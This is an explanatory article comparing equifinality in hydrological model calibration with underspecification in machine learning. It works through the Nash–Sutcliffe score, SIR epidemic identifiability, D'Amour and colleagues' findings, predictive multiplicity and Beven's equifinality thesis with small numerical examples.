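# Equifinality in environmental modelling and underspecification in machine learning

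## What are a calibrated river model and a trained neural network, and how is each judged?

Equifinality and underspecification are two research fields' names for a similar finding. Hydrologists, who study how water moves through the landscape, use *equifinality* to mean that several model structures or parameter sets are acceptable representations of a system, given the data and their errors. Machine-learning researchers use *underspecification* to mean that a training procedure can return many predictors that perform equally well on test data. People in both fields fit a model to existing data, score the fit with a single number, and then rely on the model for cases outside those data, such as the floods of the next decade or the patients of another hospital. If many models have the same score, the score alone is no reason to rely on one over another.

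### A river model and its calibration

A rainfall-runoff model is a set of equations that converts a series of rainfall figures into a series of stream discharges. Discharge is the volume of water that passes a point on the river in a given time. Peel and McMahon, in *Historical development of rainfall-runoff modeling*, counted 279 such models in the journal literature. About three quarters of them are "conceptual" models, in which a few linked storage tanks represent the soil, groundwater and channels of the catchment (the land that drains to the point of interest).

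GR4J is a small river model with two stores and four parameters. Claude Michel began it in the early 1980s at Cemagref, a French public research institute, and according to eWater's *GR4J*, a software manual, the first version had a single parameter. The model's inputs are daily rainfall and potential evapotranspiration, which is the water that air and plants would take up if there were always enough. Rain fills the first store, which behaves roughly like soil. Evaporation draws it down, and some water leaks onward. The model spreads the onward flow over several days because rain from a far hillside reaches the gauge later than rain that falls beside it. A second store then releases water gradually to the stream, and a further term adds or removes water that the catchment exchanges with its surroundings.

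The four parameters, as INRAE's *Daily hydrological model GR4J* lists them, are these:

- X1, the capacity of the first ("production") store, in millimetres
- X2, the coefficient of water exchange, in millimetres per day
- X3, the one-day capacity of the second ("routing") store, in millimetres
- X4, the length of the spreading in time, in days

Modellers cannot measure X1, because no such tank exists under the hillside. They find its value by calibration, adjusting the parameters until the model's output matches observations. A computer program usually does this. It picks four parameter values, runs the model through several years of recorded weather, and compares the simulated discharge with the gauged discharge. It then changes the values and repeats the process until the match stops improving.

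Other models have many more parameters. The Stanford Watershed Model of the early 1960s needed values for about 30. Later developers realised that records of rain and discharge contain too little information to determine so many, so they reduced the number, and Peel and McMahon report a consensus of three to five. Physically based models, which make up 13% of the models Peel and McMahon counted, solve equations for the flow of water through soil and channels. Their parameters can in principle be measured, but a field measurement covers a small patch of soil and a model cell covers a far larger one, so in practice modellers calibrate these models too.

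### The score hydrologists use

"Matches observations" needs a number. The usual one in hydrology is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which dates from 1970. It is 1 minus the squared error of the model divided by the variance of the observations:

NSE = 1 − [ sum of (observed − simulated)² ] / [ sum of (observed − mean of observed)² ]

Take five invented daily discharges, in cubic metres per second, and two invented model runs.

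| Day | Observed | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 6 | 6 |
| NSE | | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The observations average 5. Their distances from that average are −3, −1, 5, 1 and −2, and the squares of these add up to 40. Run A is wrong by 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1. The squares of these errors add up to 6, so its score is 1 − 6/40, or 0.85. Run B comes closer to the flood peak but then drains too slowly. Its squared errors also add up to 6, so it gets the same score even though its mistakes are quite different.

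A perfect run scores 1. A model that predicts the mean flow of 5 every day has a total squared error of 40 and scores 0. Hydrologists therefore read a score of 0 as no better than the mean, as Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) explain in *Inherent benchmark or not?*. The score has no lower limit. Because the formula squares the errors, floods dominate the score. A run that is exact on four days but gives 6 instead of 10 at the peak scores 0.60, while an error of 1 on the last, dry day lowers the score by only 0.025.

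The NSE also depends on its denominator, which is smaller when the flow varies less. Suppose a calmer river had flows of 4, 4, 7, 6 and 4. The same total squared error of 6 would now score 0.25, although the model is no further from the truth. Williams complained in 2025 that the NSE confounds a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow, and wanted hydrologists to stop using it to judge accuracy. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, accept that his concerns are valid. Strongly seasonal flow can inflate the score. In some high mountain catchments, one can score above 0.8 without a model by predicting, for each calendar day, the average flow on that day in other years. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, examined the published output of 18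 models and found the highest scores in strongly seasonal catchments, where the models were worse than elsewhere at reproducing the differences between years. The meaning of an NSE of 0.8 therefore depends on what a trivial guess would score on the same river.

Even so, hydrologists keep using the score, partly out of habit. In *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024) found that the score is part of hydrology's research culture and does not appear in adjacent fields. They describe a lock-in that has kept alternatives out.

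A good score on the years used for calibration is weaker evidence for a model than a good score on other years, because the parameters may have been fitted to chance features of the record. Modellers can therefore hold back some years or catchments from calibration and score the model on those. Of the 18 models that Ruzzante and colleagues examined, some had been tested on unseen years and some on unseen catchments. For the rest, the developers had either made no such split or described it too vaguely to use.

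### Training a network

A neural network is also a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that sorts photographs typically has millions of them. It multiplies a photograph's pixel values by weights and adds them up through a series of layers, then outputs a label such as "diseased" or "healthy". No single weight corresponds to anything a doctor could identify, whereas the stores in GR4J at least resemble parts of a catchment.

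Training is the neural network's equivalent of calibration. The developer chooses a loss, a formula whose value is larger the further the output is from the correct label. The program starts with random weights, computes the loss on a small batch of labelled photographs, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch, often for many thousands of rounds. A hydrologist who calibrates a river model for the highest NSE does something very similar. The observations fix the denominator of the NSE formula, so raising the NSE means reducing the squared error, which is also a common loss for networks that predict quantities.

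Chance affects at least two parts of training, the starting weights and the order of the photographs. A computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed, and running the program again with the same seed reproduces them. Changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the order. Developers normally have no reason to prefer one seed over another.

To judge the result, developers keep some of the labelled photographs out of the training, selecting them at random, and count how many of these the network labels correctly. This is its held-out performance: accuracy on data drawn from the same source as the training data but not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put the procedure in symbols. Call the source of the data P, the network f and the loss ℓ.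 Training looks for an f with a low risk,

R(f) = the average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over pairs (X, Y) from P,

where X is an input and Y its correct label. Nobody can compute this average over everything P might produce, and the held-out photographs serve to estimate it. A good result supports a promise about the network's average performance on future data from P.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on. It can occur when a hospital buys a new camera, for example, or when the images contain more noise. Testing a network on held-out photographs from the old source cannot show how it will perform after such a shift. River models are also used under shifted conditions. Peel and McMahon list "what-if" studies of changes in land use and climate among the standard uses of rainfall-runoff models, and these studies deliberately simulate a catchment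 under conditions that differ from the record.

### Where the two words come from

*Equifinality* is the older term. Ludwig von Bertalanffy used it in his *General System Theory* (1968), and it has a long history in geomorphology, the study of landforms. There it means that similar landforms can result from quite different processes and histories, so the shape of a valley may not be enough to tell what made it. Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, applied the word to models. Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019), in *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, trace his first use of it in hydrology to 1975, but the proposal to base the evaluation of environmental models on it came in a 1993 paper. The fullest statement is Beven (2005), *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, which hydrologists usually cite as 2006, the year of the *Journal of Hydrology* volume that contains it.

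In the manifesto, Beven argues that there are "many acceptable representations that cannot be easily rejected", and that a modeller should take all of them into account when estimating how uncertain a prediction is. He calls a model, together with its parameter set, *behavioural* if it has passed the stated tests of acceptability. Some behavioural models will fit better than others, but Beven does not think this justifies discarding the rest, because there are errors in the data and in the equations. GLUE, the method he and Andrew Binley published in 1992, puts this into practice. Khatami and colleagues give a similar working definition, in which different model structures or parameter sets are equally capable of reproducing a similar, but not necessarily identical, outcome.

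Hydrologists already had words for some of this, including *non-uniqueness* and *non-identifiability*. In the manifesto, Beven treats these two together and contrasts equifinality with both. He writes that modellers have mostly used them to describe a difficulty in the search. The score can be pictured as a landscape over all possible parameter values, with many peaks of almost the same height, and the search program may stop on the wrong one. People who describe the problem this way still assume that a highest peak exists and, by implication, that it marks the true description of the catchment, in which case better search programs would solve the problem.

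Equifinality contradicts that supposition, as the five invented discharges show. Floods are difficult to gauge, and a 10% error at the peak is plausible. If the true flow on day 3 was 9 instead of 10, run A scores 0.90 and run B 0.84. If it was 11, run A scores 0.78 and run B 0.82. Which run is the "optimum" therefore depends on a measurement error of unknown size, and improving the search will not help. Beven holds that even a mathematically perfect model would be subject to equifinality as long as its inputs, and the measurements used to check it, contain errors. He also applies the term to more than parameter values, because two acceptable models may give different accounts of how water reaches the river, and so of the catchment itself.

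Beven accepts that the main pattern of a catchment's response to rain, how fast the flow rises and how slowly it falls, can often be identified quite well. But many different models reproduce that pattern, and it is unclear which to choose. He repeats in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences* (Beven, 2026) that modellers should expect many formulations that might be acceptable given the uncertainties in the data, with no clear optimum.

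*Underspecification*, as used here, dates from a 2020 preprint by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and 38 co-authors, most of them at Google. They took the idea from elementary algebra, where a system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions and the equations give no basis for choosing among them. Machine-learning researchers already knew that training a network also has many solutions, and some had studied the consequences under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour and colleagues added the claim that underspecification explains many failures of networks in actual use.

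D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed and reported that, despite equal held-out performance, the networks often behaved differently on other data. This suggests that the familiar explanation of such failures, that networks learn the wrong cue because it helps them predict the labels in the training data, is not the whole explanation. In one case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they already think are cancerous. Any network with the best possible held-out performance would have to use those marks, so two identically trained networks should fail in the same way.

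They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. These predictors form the *near-optimal set*, which contains every predictor in the model class whose held-out error is about as low as the best one's. The set may well contain a network that relies on the right features, but a pipeline that checks only held-out performance cannot distinguish that network from the others, so which member it returns is arbitrary.

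The journal version, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) under the same title, words the definition slightly differently. A pipeline is now the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and it is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong *test* performance. The preprint's definition used held-out performance in the training domain. Under the later definition, whether a pipeline is underspecified depends on which tests the developers include. If they add a test on photographs from a second camera and discard the networks that fail it, the pipeline may become less underspecified, even with the same architecture and training data.

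## Why can models that fit the same data predict different things?

A model's fit to the data sometimes depends only on a combination of its parameters, while its forecast depends on each parameter separately. Many sets of parameter values then fit the data equally well but give different forecasts. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter epidemic model.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

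The SIR model, a standard starting point in epidemiology, sorts a population of N people into the susceptible (S), who can catch the disease, the infected (I), who can pass it on, and the recovered (R), who can do neither. Its equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dS/dt = −β (I/N) S

dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is susceptible, each infected person infects about β others a day. A fraction 1/D of infected people recovers each day.

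Early in an epidemic S is nearly equal to N, so the second equation simplifies to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early counts of the infected therefore fix that difference, and say almost nothing about β or D alone.

Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day, so that infections double about once a week. If people stay infectious for 7 days, β must be 0.1 + 1/7, or 0.243. If they stay infectious for 28 days, β must be 0.136. A person with the shorter infection infects more people per day but over fewer days, and the growth rate is the same. However, the two infections have different reproduction numbers. The reproduction number R0 is the number of people one infected person infects while everyone else is susceptible. It equals β × D, which is 1.7 for the 7-day infection and 3.8 for the 28-day one.

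The height of the peak depends on R0. Write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0 s). For an epidemic that starts with almost nobody infected, this gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0. Infections stop rising when s has fallen to 1/R0, because each infected person then infects only one other. At that point the formula becomes

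infected share at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

| Infectious period D | β per day | R0 | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.100 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 7 days | 0.243 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 28 days | 0.136 | 3.8 | 39% |

These figures are illustrative calculations from the equations, not results from D'Amour and colleagues. Their paper plots two curves that fit the early data identically but have peaks "orders of magnitude apart". The one-day row shows how much the infectious period must change to produce such a gap.

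In a city of a million people where ten are infected at the start, the 7-day and 28-day versions both give nearly 1,500 infected after 50 days, differing by less than 1%. At the peak, the 7-day version gives about 100,000 infected and the 28-day version about 386,000. To stop the epidemic from growing, people would have to cut transmission by the fraction 1 − 1/R0, which is 41% in the 7-day version and 74% in the 28-day version.

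D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the equations were exactly right and the data had none of the measurement errors that river modellers face. They then fitted β and D by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step and is also used to train neural networks. The program started from a guess for D and arrived at a pair of values with the right growth rate, but which pair depended on the guess. When they drew the guesses from a different distribution, the spread of forecasts changed. The spread therefore partly reflected how they had chosen the guesses, so it did not measure the probability of a large epidemic.

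### Would more data have settled it?

More data would eventually determine D. The difference of less than 1% on day 50 arises because slightly different numbers of susceptible people have been infected in the two versions, and it grows as the epidemic does. With perfect counts, even the small early difference would distinguish 7 days from 28. Modellers therefore distinguish two kinds of identifiability, which *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) defines for this case. A model is *structurally identifiable* if only one set of parameter values is consistent with noise-free data. It is *practically identifiable* if different values can be told apart using noisy data.

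The SIR model can pass the structural test but do badly on the practical one. Melikechi and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 3 in a population of ten million, added random noise to the daily new infections, and fitted β and D, repeating this 1,000 times. The estimates of β and D lay close to a line along which β − 1/D hardly changed, but the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data extended to about the epidemic's peak. Smaller measurement errors or more data points can fix this kind of problem, according to *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024). Information from other sources can also fix it. For example, doctors who follow individual patients can estimate D directly, and the early growth rate then gives β.

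Other parameters stay ambiguous however long the record is. In *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (2024), Keeling and Dyson simulated daily hospital admissions in an epidemic that peaked on day 50, and fitted an SIR model to longer and longer stretches of them. Up to day 40, the fits recovered only the growth rate. Near the peak, they also recovered the infectious period. But they never recovered the share of people susceptible at the start or the share of infections that lead to hospital, only the product of the two. The simulation used 50% and 10% for these shares. If everyone had been susceptible and 5% of infections had led to hospital, a transmission rate half as high would have produced the same admissions, with twice as many people infected. A survey of who was already immune could distinguish these cases, but further weeks of admissions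 cannot. *Introductory overview of identifiability analysis* (2019), written for environmental modellers, describes the problem as whether the right type of data is available.

The right type of data depends on what else is unknown. Health services record only some infections, and early growth in reported cases looks the same whatever fraction they record. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* gives conditions under which data from after the exponential phase identify both this fraction and the transmission rate. These data no longer suffice if the share of people immune at the start is also unknown. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* found many combinations of reporting fraction, transmission rate and initial immunity that produce the same growth rate and the same final number of reported cases.

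A modeller can check for both structural and practical non-identifiability with a profile likelihood. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, recommend it over an older method based on the curvature of the fit at its best point. The modeller holds one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others at each value, and plots how good the best fit is. *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) describes three typical shapes. A flat line means that the other parameters can always compensate, so the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. A curve that falls away from a best value but levels off on one or both sides indicates practical non-identifiability, because the data exclude some values but leave the range open at one or both ends. If the curve drops quickly to zero on both sides, the data confine the parameter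 to a finite range.

England faced this problem in practice in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus arrived. Its growth advantage over the earlier Delta variant, about 0.4 a day, was easy to measure. Keeling and Dyson later refitted a model from that period to the data available at successive dates. When they used data up to mid-December and assumed that Omicron's other characteristics matched Delta's, the model projected a peak of more than 20,000 hospital admissions a day, which was far too high. When they estimated those characteristics as well, most projections did not capture the true peak until the data ran to 11 January, and not all of them did until 16 January, when admissions had visibly turned. Ambiguous parameters were only one cause of the error. Omicron's growth advantage had also roughly halved around 13 December, which Keeling and Dyson attribute to a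 sudden change in people's behaviour, and no fit to earlier data could have anticipated that.

### More unknowns than equations

The early epidemic gives one equation, β − 1/D = 0.1, for two unknowns. Linear models can be underdetermined in the same way. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training case x₁ equals x₂ and y is twice their common value. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 then fit the training data perfectly, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). These three sets of weights all predict 6 for a new case with x₁ = x₂ = 3, but they predict 6, 0 and 15 for one with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.

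The same holds for a linear model with any number of weights. Let each row of a table X be one training input, and let v be a set of changes to the weights for which Xv = 0. Adding v to the weights leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged, but changes the prediction for a new input x by x·v. That change is zero if x is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and otherwise it can be any size. A nonzero v always exists when the model has more weights than training cases.

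Near-duplicate inputs have almost the same effect, and they are common in genetics because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Each model used a different set of variants, with one from each cluster of closely correlated variants. The models had similar errors on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their errors varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British, and a model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

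Neural networks usually have more weights than training cases, but they are not linear, and training does not choose among the solutions at random. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also analysed a simplified network, the random-feature model, whose predictions they could work out mathematically:

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

W contains the first-layer weights, which are drawn at random and then stay fixed. The function σ transforms each neuron's output, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights, θ. With at least as many neurons as training cases, many values of θ can fit the data exactly. The analysis uses the θ whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, which is the solution gradient descent would reach if it started from zero. Because this determines θ, only the draw of W remains arbitrary.

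In the limit of very large networks and data sets, any two draws of W give networks with the same held-out error. D'Amour and colleagues added one small, fixed vector to every test input, chosen to raise the error of one network. That network's error roughly tripled, while the error of a network with a different draw of W barely rose. Simulations with 80 input variables agreed with the formulas.

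The result shows that every such network has a direction in which a small shift damages it. This direction depends on the random draw and can't be detected from held-out error. The result doesn't show how often a natural shift, such as a new hospital camera, would point in a bad direction, because the researchers chose the shift using full knowledge of the network. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments on full-scale networks.

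### Which differences matter?

Two models can differ in ways that do not affect any forecast. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the network's weights but not its output for any input. A layer of 10 neurons has 3.6 million such orderings, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of the layers' separate counts as a lower bound for a network with several layers. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues other changes that leave the output the same, such as doubling the incoming weights of a common type of neuron and halving the outgoing ones. If two networks trained from different random seeds have different weights, that alone is therefore not evidence that they will behave differently.

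Researchers often try to explain how a network computes its answers by recording which inputs produce similar activity inside it. Reordering the neurons leaves these similarities unchanged. But Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a network with spare neurons can also contain duplicates, or neurons whose effects on the output cancel, and that these can change the similarities. They constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated patterns of internal similarity. This suggests that an earlier claim by Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, is too strong. They had claimed that if two networks represent data differently inside, their outputs must differ on some input.

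When parameters represent something in the world, it can matter which values are true even if the predictions are the same. The two accounts of hospital admissions above, with half or all of the population susceptible, give identical forecasts of admissions, much as two orderings of neurons give identical labels. But a health ministry would want to know which account is true, because twice as many people are infected in one as in the other.

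Other models compute different functions but still agree on all the data that matter for a given use. Models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), for example, make the same predictions as long as x₁ and x₂ stay equal. Either model can be used to predict such cases, but they give opposite answers about which variable drives y. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) treats it as an argument against drawing conclusions about the world from one model's explanation. Beven has a similar worry about river models that fit equally well but route the water differently.

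Equally accurate models may disagree about individual cases even when the data have not shifted. Marx and colleagues call this *predictive multiplicity*. Their smallest example has 100 cases in four groups, and four classifiers that each separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line.

| Inputs | Cases | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes |
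| 0, 1 | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 25 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each classifier gets 75 cases right, and no straight line does better. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four agree on none. Marx and colleagues use two measures of this disagreement. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the chosen model with one competitor, and *ambiguity* is the share of cases that at least one competitor would label differently. In a data set on reoffending that the news organisation ProPublica compiled, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of the people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

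High accuracy limits how often two models can disagree in this way. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers with 25% error rates can disagree on at most half the cases, as in the table, and two with 1% error rates on at most 2%. This limit applies to predicted labels, not predicted probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two models with identical yes-or-no predictions that put the same individual's risk at 9.3% and at 40.0%. The limit also holds only for the data on which the models achieved those error rates, so they may disagree more often after a distribution shift.

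Predictive multiplicity matters little to a developer who needs a good average, but it matters a great deal to a person whose parole depends on which model is chosen. Comparing total accuracies does not reveal it, and Heljakka and colleagues fairly criticise D'Amour and colleagues for measuring only those. However, D'Amour and colleagues were looking for models that perform equally well until the data shift and then differ in performance.

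The two epidemic models are a nearly pure case of this, since they agree to within 1% for 50 days and then differ by a factor of almost four. The random-feature networks are a mixed case. Before the shift, their outputs already differ about as much as their equal errors allow. After it, those differences no longer balance out, so the networks' average errors differ too. In both examples, the disagreement matters for prediction as soon as someone uses the model beyond its original data. It also matters for explanation, because at most one of the two epidemic models has the right infectious period.

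## What do hydrologists find when they look for every model that fits?

A calibration program returns only the best parameter set it could find. To see whether other sets do almost as well, hydrologists draw many at random, run the model with each, and score every run. These experiments are one origin of the equifinality thesis. Beven reports that they commonly reveal good fits far from the supposed optimum for any reasonably complex model.

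### One dot for each run

Page, Beven and colleagues (2003), in *Investigating the uncertainty in predicting responses to atmospheric deposition*, ran such an experiment on the Afon Gwy, a Welsh catchment of under four square kilometres. Their model, MAGIC (the Model of Acidification of Groundwater in Catchments), simulates how acid rain changes a catchment's chemistry over decades. They ran it for the years 1851 to 2041 with nine million parameter sets, scored each run on how well its chemistry matched the measurements, and accepted 5,700 runs as behavioural.

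The manifesto displays this experiment in *dotty plots*. Each plot covers one parameter and has a dot for every run. The dot's horizontal position is the parameter's value in that run, and its vertical position is the run's score. The other parameters also vary from dot to dot, but the plot does not show them. The researchers varied twelve parameters of MAGIC, and the manifesto includes plots for six.

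The upper edge of the cloud in a dotty plot shows the best fit found at each value of the parameter, so it approximates the profile likelihood described earlier. If the edge rises to a peak, a good run needs a value near that peak. If the edge is flat, good runs exist at every value, provided the other parameters suit. For the early SIR epidemic with a growth rate of 0.1 a day, the plot for the infectious period D would have a flat edge, because every D has a β that gives the right growth. The plot for β would have no good runs below 0.1 and a flat edge above it.

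The acceptable MAGIC runs were spread widely across the ranges of most parameters. Even so, the measurements did exclude a lot, since more than 99.9% of the sets failed. They mostly excluded combinations, so that a value which fails alongside some values of the other parameters succeeds alongside others. (With twelve parameters the percentage is also less impressive than it looks. If the draws were even, keeping 54% of each parameter's range would leave the same share of sets.)

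This matters for models with hundreds or thousands of parameters, which nobody can calibrate one by one. Modellers take many of the values from the literature, by soil or vegetation type. Beven (2001), in *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?*, warns that many of those values came from calibration elsewhere. Values that worked in their original sets can still fail when combined.

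### A better search, or no best set?

In the 1970s, Johnston and Pilgrim tried for more than two years to find a unique parameter set for one rainfall-runoff model, and failed. Qingyun Duan and colleagues at the University of Arizona investigated why in *Effective and efficient global optimization for conceptual rainfall‐runoff models* (1992). They used SIXPAR, a six-parameter simplification of a model the US National Weather Service uses to forecast rivers, and generated the "observations" with SIXPAR itself. The rainfall and the equations were therefore free of error, and a correct parameter set existed.

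The usual search programs still had a very low probability of finding it. Duan, Sorooshian and Gupta (1994), in *Optimal use of the SCE-UA global optimization method for calibrating watershed models*, list the reasons. In the earlier landscape picture, with height now representing error, SIXPAR has several large basins, each containing many small pits. The surface is rough. Near the best point, changing some parameters hardly affects the error, and interactions between the parameters' effects create long curved ridges.

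Duan and colleagues concluded that the search programs were too weak and built a stronger one, SCE-UA. It scatters parameter sets over the whole allowed space, ranks them by score and deals them into groups. Within each group, it repeatedly takes a poor set and tries to replace it with a better one, usually on the opposite side of the group's better members. After several such steps, it mixes the groups and deals the sets out again, so a group that was closing in on a minor pit gets members from better regions. SCE-UA consistently found SIXPAR's best set.

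Beven and his colleagues at Lancaster drew the opposite lesson from similar experiments. As Beven tells it, the Arizona group looked for a better way to identify the optimum, while his own group was prepared to give up the idea that it could be identified. The SIXPAR result shows that a poor search can make a problem look more ambiguous than it is, but it can't settle which group was right, because the SIXPAR model itself generated the data used to calibrate it. On a real river, where the rainfall data and the equations are partly wrong, the best parameter set usually changes when the modeller calibrates on different years, however strong the search.

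Even when observations are artificial, the parameters that fit them best may be far from the true ones. In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026), researchers generated observations from an atmospheric model with known parameter values, then searched for the best fits among runs with other values and among predictions from a fast statistical substitute for the model. For most parameters, the best-fitting sets were far from the true values. Using the full record over time and height instead of time averages made the observations much richer, but the best-fitting sets remained just as scattered.

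### The same discharge by different routes

A wide scatter of parameter values would matter little if all the runs described the same catchment. Khatami and colleagues tested this with a method they call *flux mapping*. They used SIMHYD, a daily river model with seven parameters, in which water can reach the river by three routes:

- the surface route, for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it
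- the soil route, for water that moves sideways through the soil or runs off ground that is already soaked
- the groundwater route, which releases water slowly

For each run, they calculated the share of total discharge that came by each route. The three shares add up to 100%, so each run can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent the three routes. A tight cluster means that the shares are similar across the well-fitting runs.

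They began with 222 Australian catchments that people had altered little, and used SCE-UA to find SIMHYD's best score on each. In 53 of them the best Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was at least 0.75. For these they drew a million parameter sets and kept the runs whose score came within a chosen percentage of the best. The paper presents four catchments of similar size in detail, with best scores between 0.75 and 0.78. With a margin of 5%, the results were these:

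| Catchment | Runs kept | Routes in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dombakup Brook | 252 | Mostly groundwater, none by the surface |
| Albert River | 592 | Groundwater about 45–90%, almost all the rest through the soil |
| Bremer River | 3,644 | From almost 95% soil in one run to almost 80% groundwater in another |
| Kandanga Creek | 1,270 | All three shares vary widely, by 50% or more |

A fifth catchment, Carmila Creek in Queensland, was the extreme case. Only 287 runs came within 1% of its best score, and their points were scattered over about a quarter of the triangle. More than 69,000 runs came within 5%, and they filled almost all of it. SIMHYD's best score was higher here than on the other four catchments, so a good fit did not mean that the mixture of routes was well determined. A hydrologist who calibrated SIMHYD on Carmila Creek in the ordinary way would have reported one mixture,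 with no sign that nearly any other would have fitted almost as well.

Dotty plots could not have revealed this. The accepted parameter values for the Bremer River and Kandanga Creek had almost the same distributions for all but one parameter, although the two triangles look quite different. Flux maps also understate the disagreement between runs, because they record only total volumes. Two runs that send the same volumes of water down the same routes at different times appear as the same point.

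Flux maps do not show which runs are right. The real catchment had one mixture of routes, which nobody measured and which could lie outside the cloud. Khatami and colleagues also leave open how much of a cloud's width comes from the catchment and how much from the choice of model and score. Dombakup Brook is an exception to the ambiguity, at least within SIMHYD, although a different model might describe that catchment differently.

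Measurements inside the catchment can sometimes show that a model describes it wrongly. Khatami and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ebel and Loague ran a detailed model with five different descriptions of the soil and its starting wetness. All five reproduced the discharge reasonably well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82. But when they compared the simulated water pressure in the soil with measurements at three places, four of the five scored below zero. The fifth had a discharge score of 0.76, which was not the highest.

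### Why so many sets fit

Beven traces equifinality to several causes that act together. One is that the models have too many parameters for the data. To test a new idea about a catchment, hydrologists have to add equations, which bring new parameters. They often have no new measurements for determining these parameters, so they have to estimate more and more values from the same discharge record.

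The record contains errors. Hydrologists estimate the rain over a whole catchment from a few gauges. They usually infer discharge from the height of the water, and this inference is least reliable in very high and very low flows. Some of the water may also pass around or beneath the stream gauge. Beven points out that some records contain storms in which more water left the catchment than fell on it as rain. No correct model can reproduce such a storm, but a calibration program will still adjust the parameters to get closer to it.

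The equations are wrong as well, partly because of scale. Suppose half of a hillside can absorb 10 mm of rain an hour and the other half 30 mm. If 20 mm falls in an hour, the first half sheds 10 mm, which is 5 mm averaged over the hillside. A model that gives the whole hillside the average capacity of 20 mm sheds nothing. Calibration must lower the capacity to 15 mm to get the right runoff from this storm, but that value describes neither half and would be wrong for a heavier storm.

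The last cause Beven names is that a measured quantity and a simulated one can have the same name but be different things, so even a perfect simulation would disagree with some measurements. A model may calculate soil moisture as an average over a block several metres across, while a soil sample measures it at one point and a common electrical probe measures it over a few tens of centimetres. Radar between boreholes covers several metres, but converting its signal to soil moisture requires another model with its own parameters.

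The modeller can't see these causes separately, because the difference between simulated and gauged discharge on any given day is a single number to which all of them may have contributed.

### How a parameter hides a rainfall error

Because only the total error is visible, a change in one part of the model can cancel a mistake in another. For example, an invented model has a single soil store, which is empty at the end of the summer. Rain fills the store first, and only the excess reaches the river. The modeller starts with a capacity of 40 mm. The rain gauge records a storm of 50 mm, so the model sends 10 mm to the river, but the river carried 20 mm.

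The modeller can correct this in two ways. Run A reduces the store's capacity to 30 mm, so 50 − 30 = 20 mm reaches the river. Run B keeps the capacity at 40 mm but multiplies the measured rainfall by 1.2, on the assumption that the gauge caught too little rain, so 60 − 40 = 20 mm reaches the river. Any capacity C and multiplier m for which 50m − C = 20 would fit equally well.

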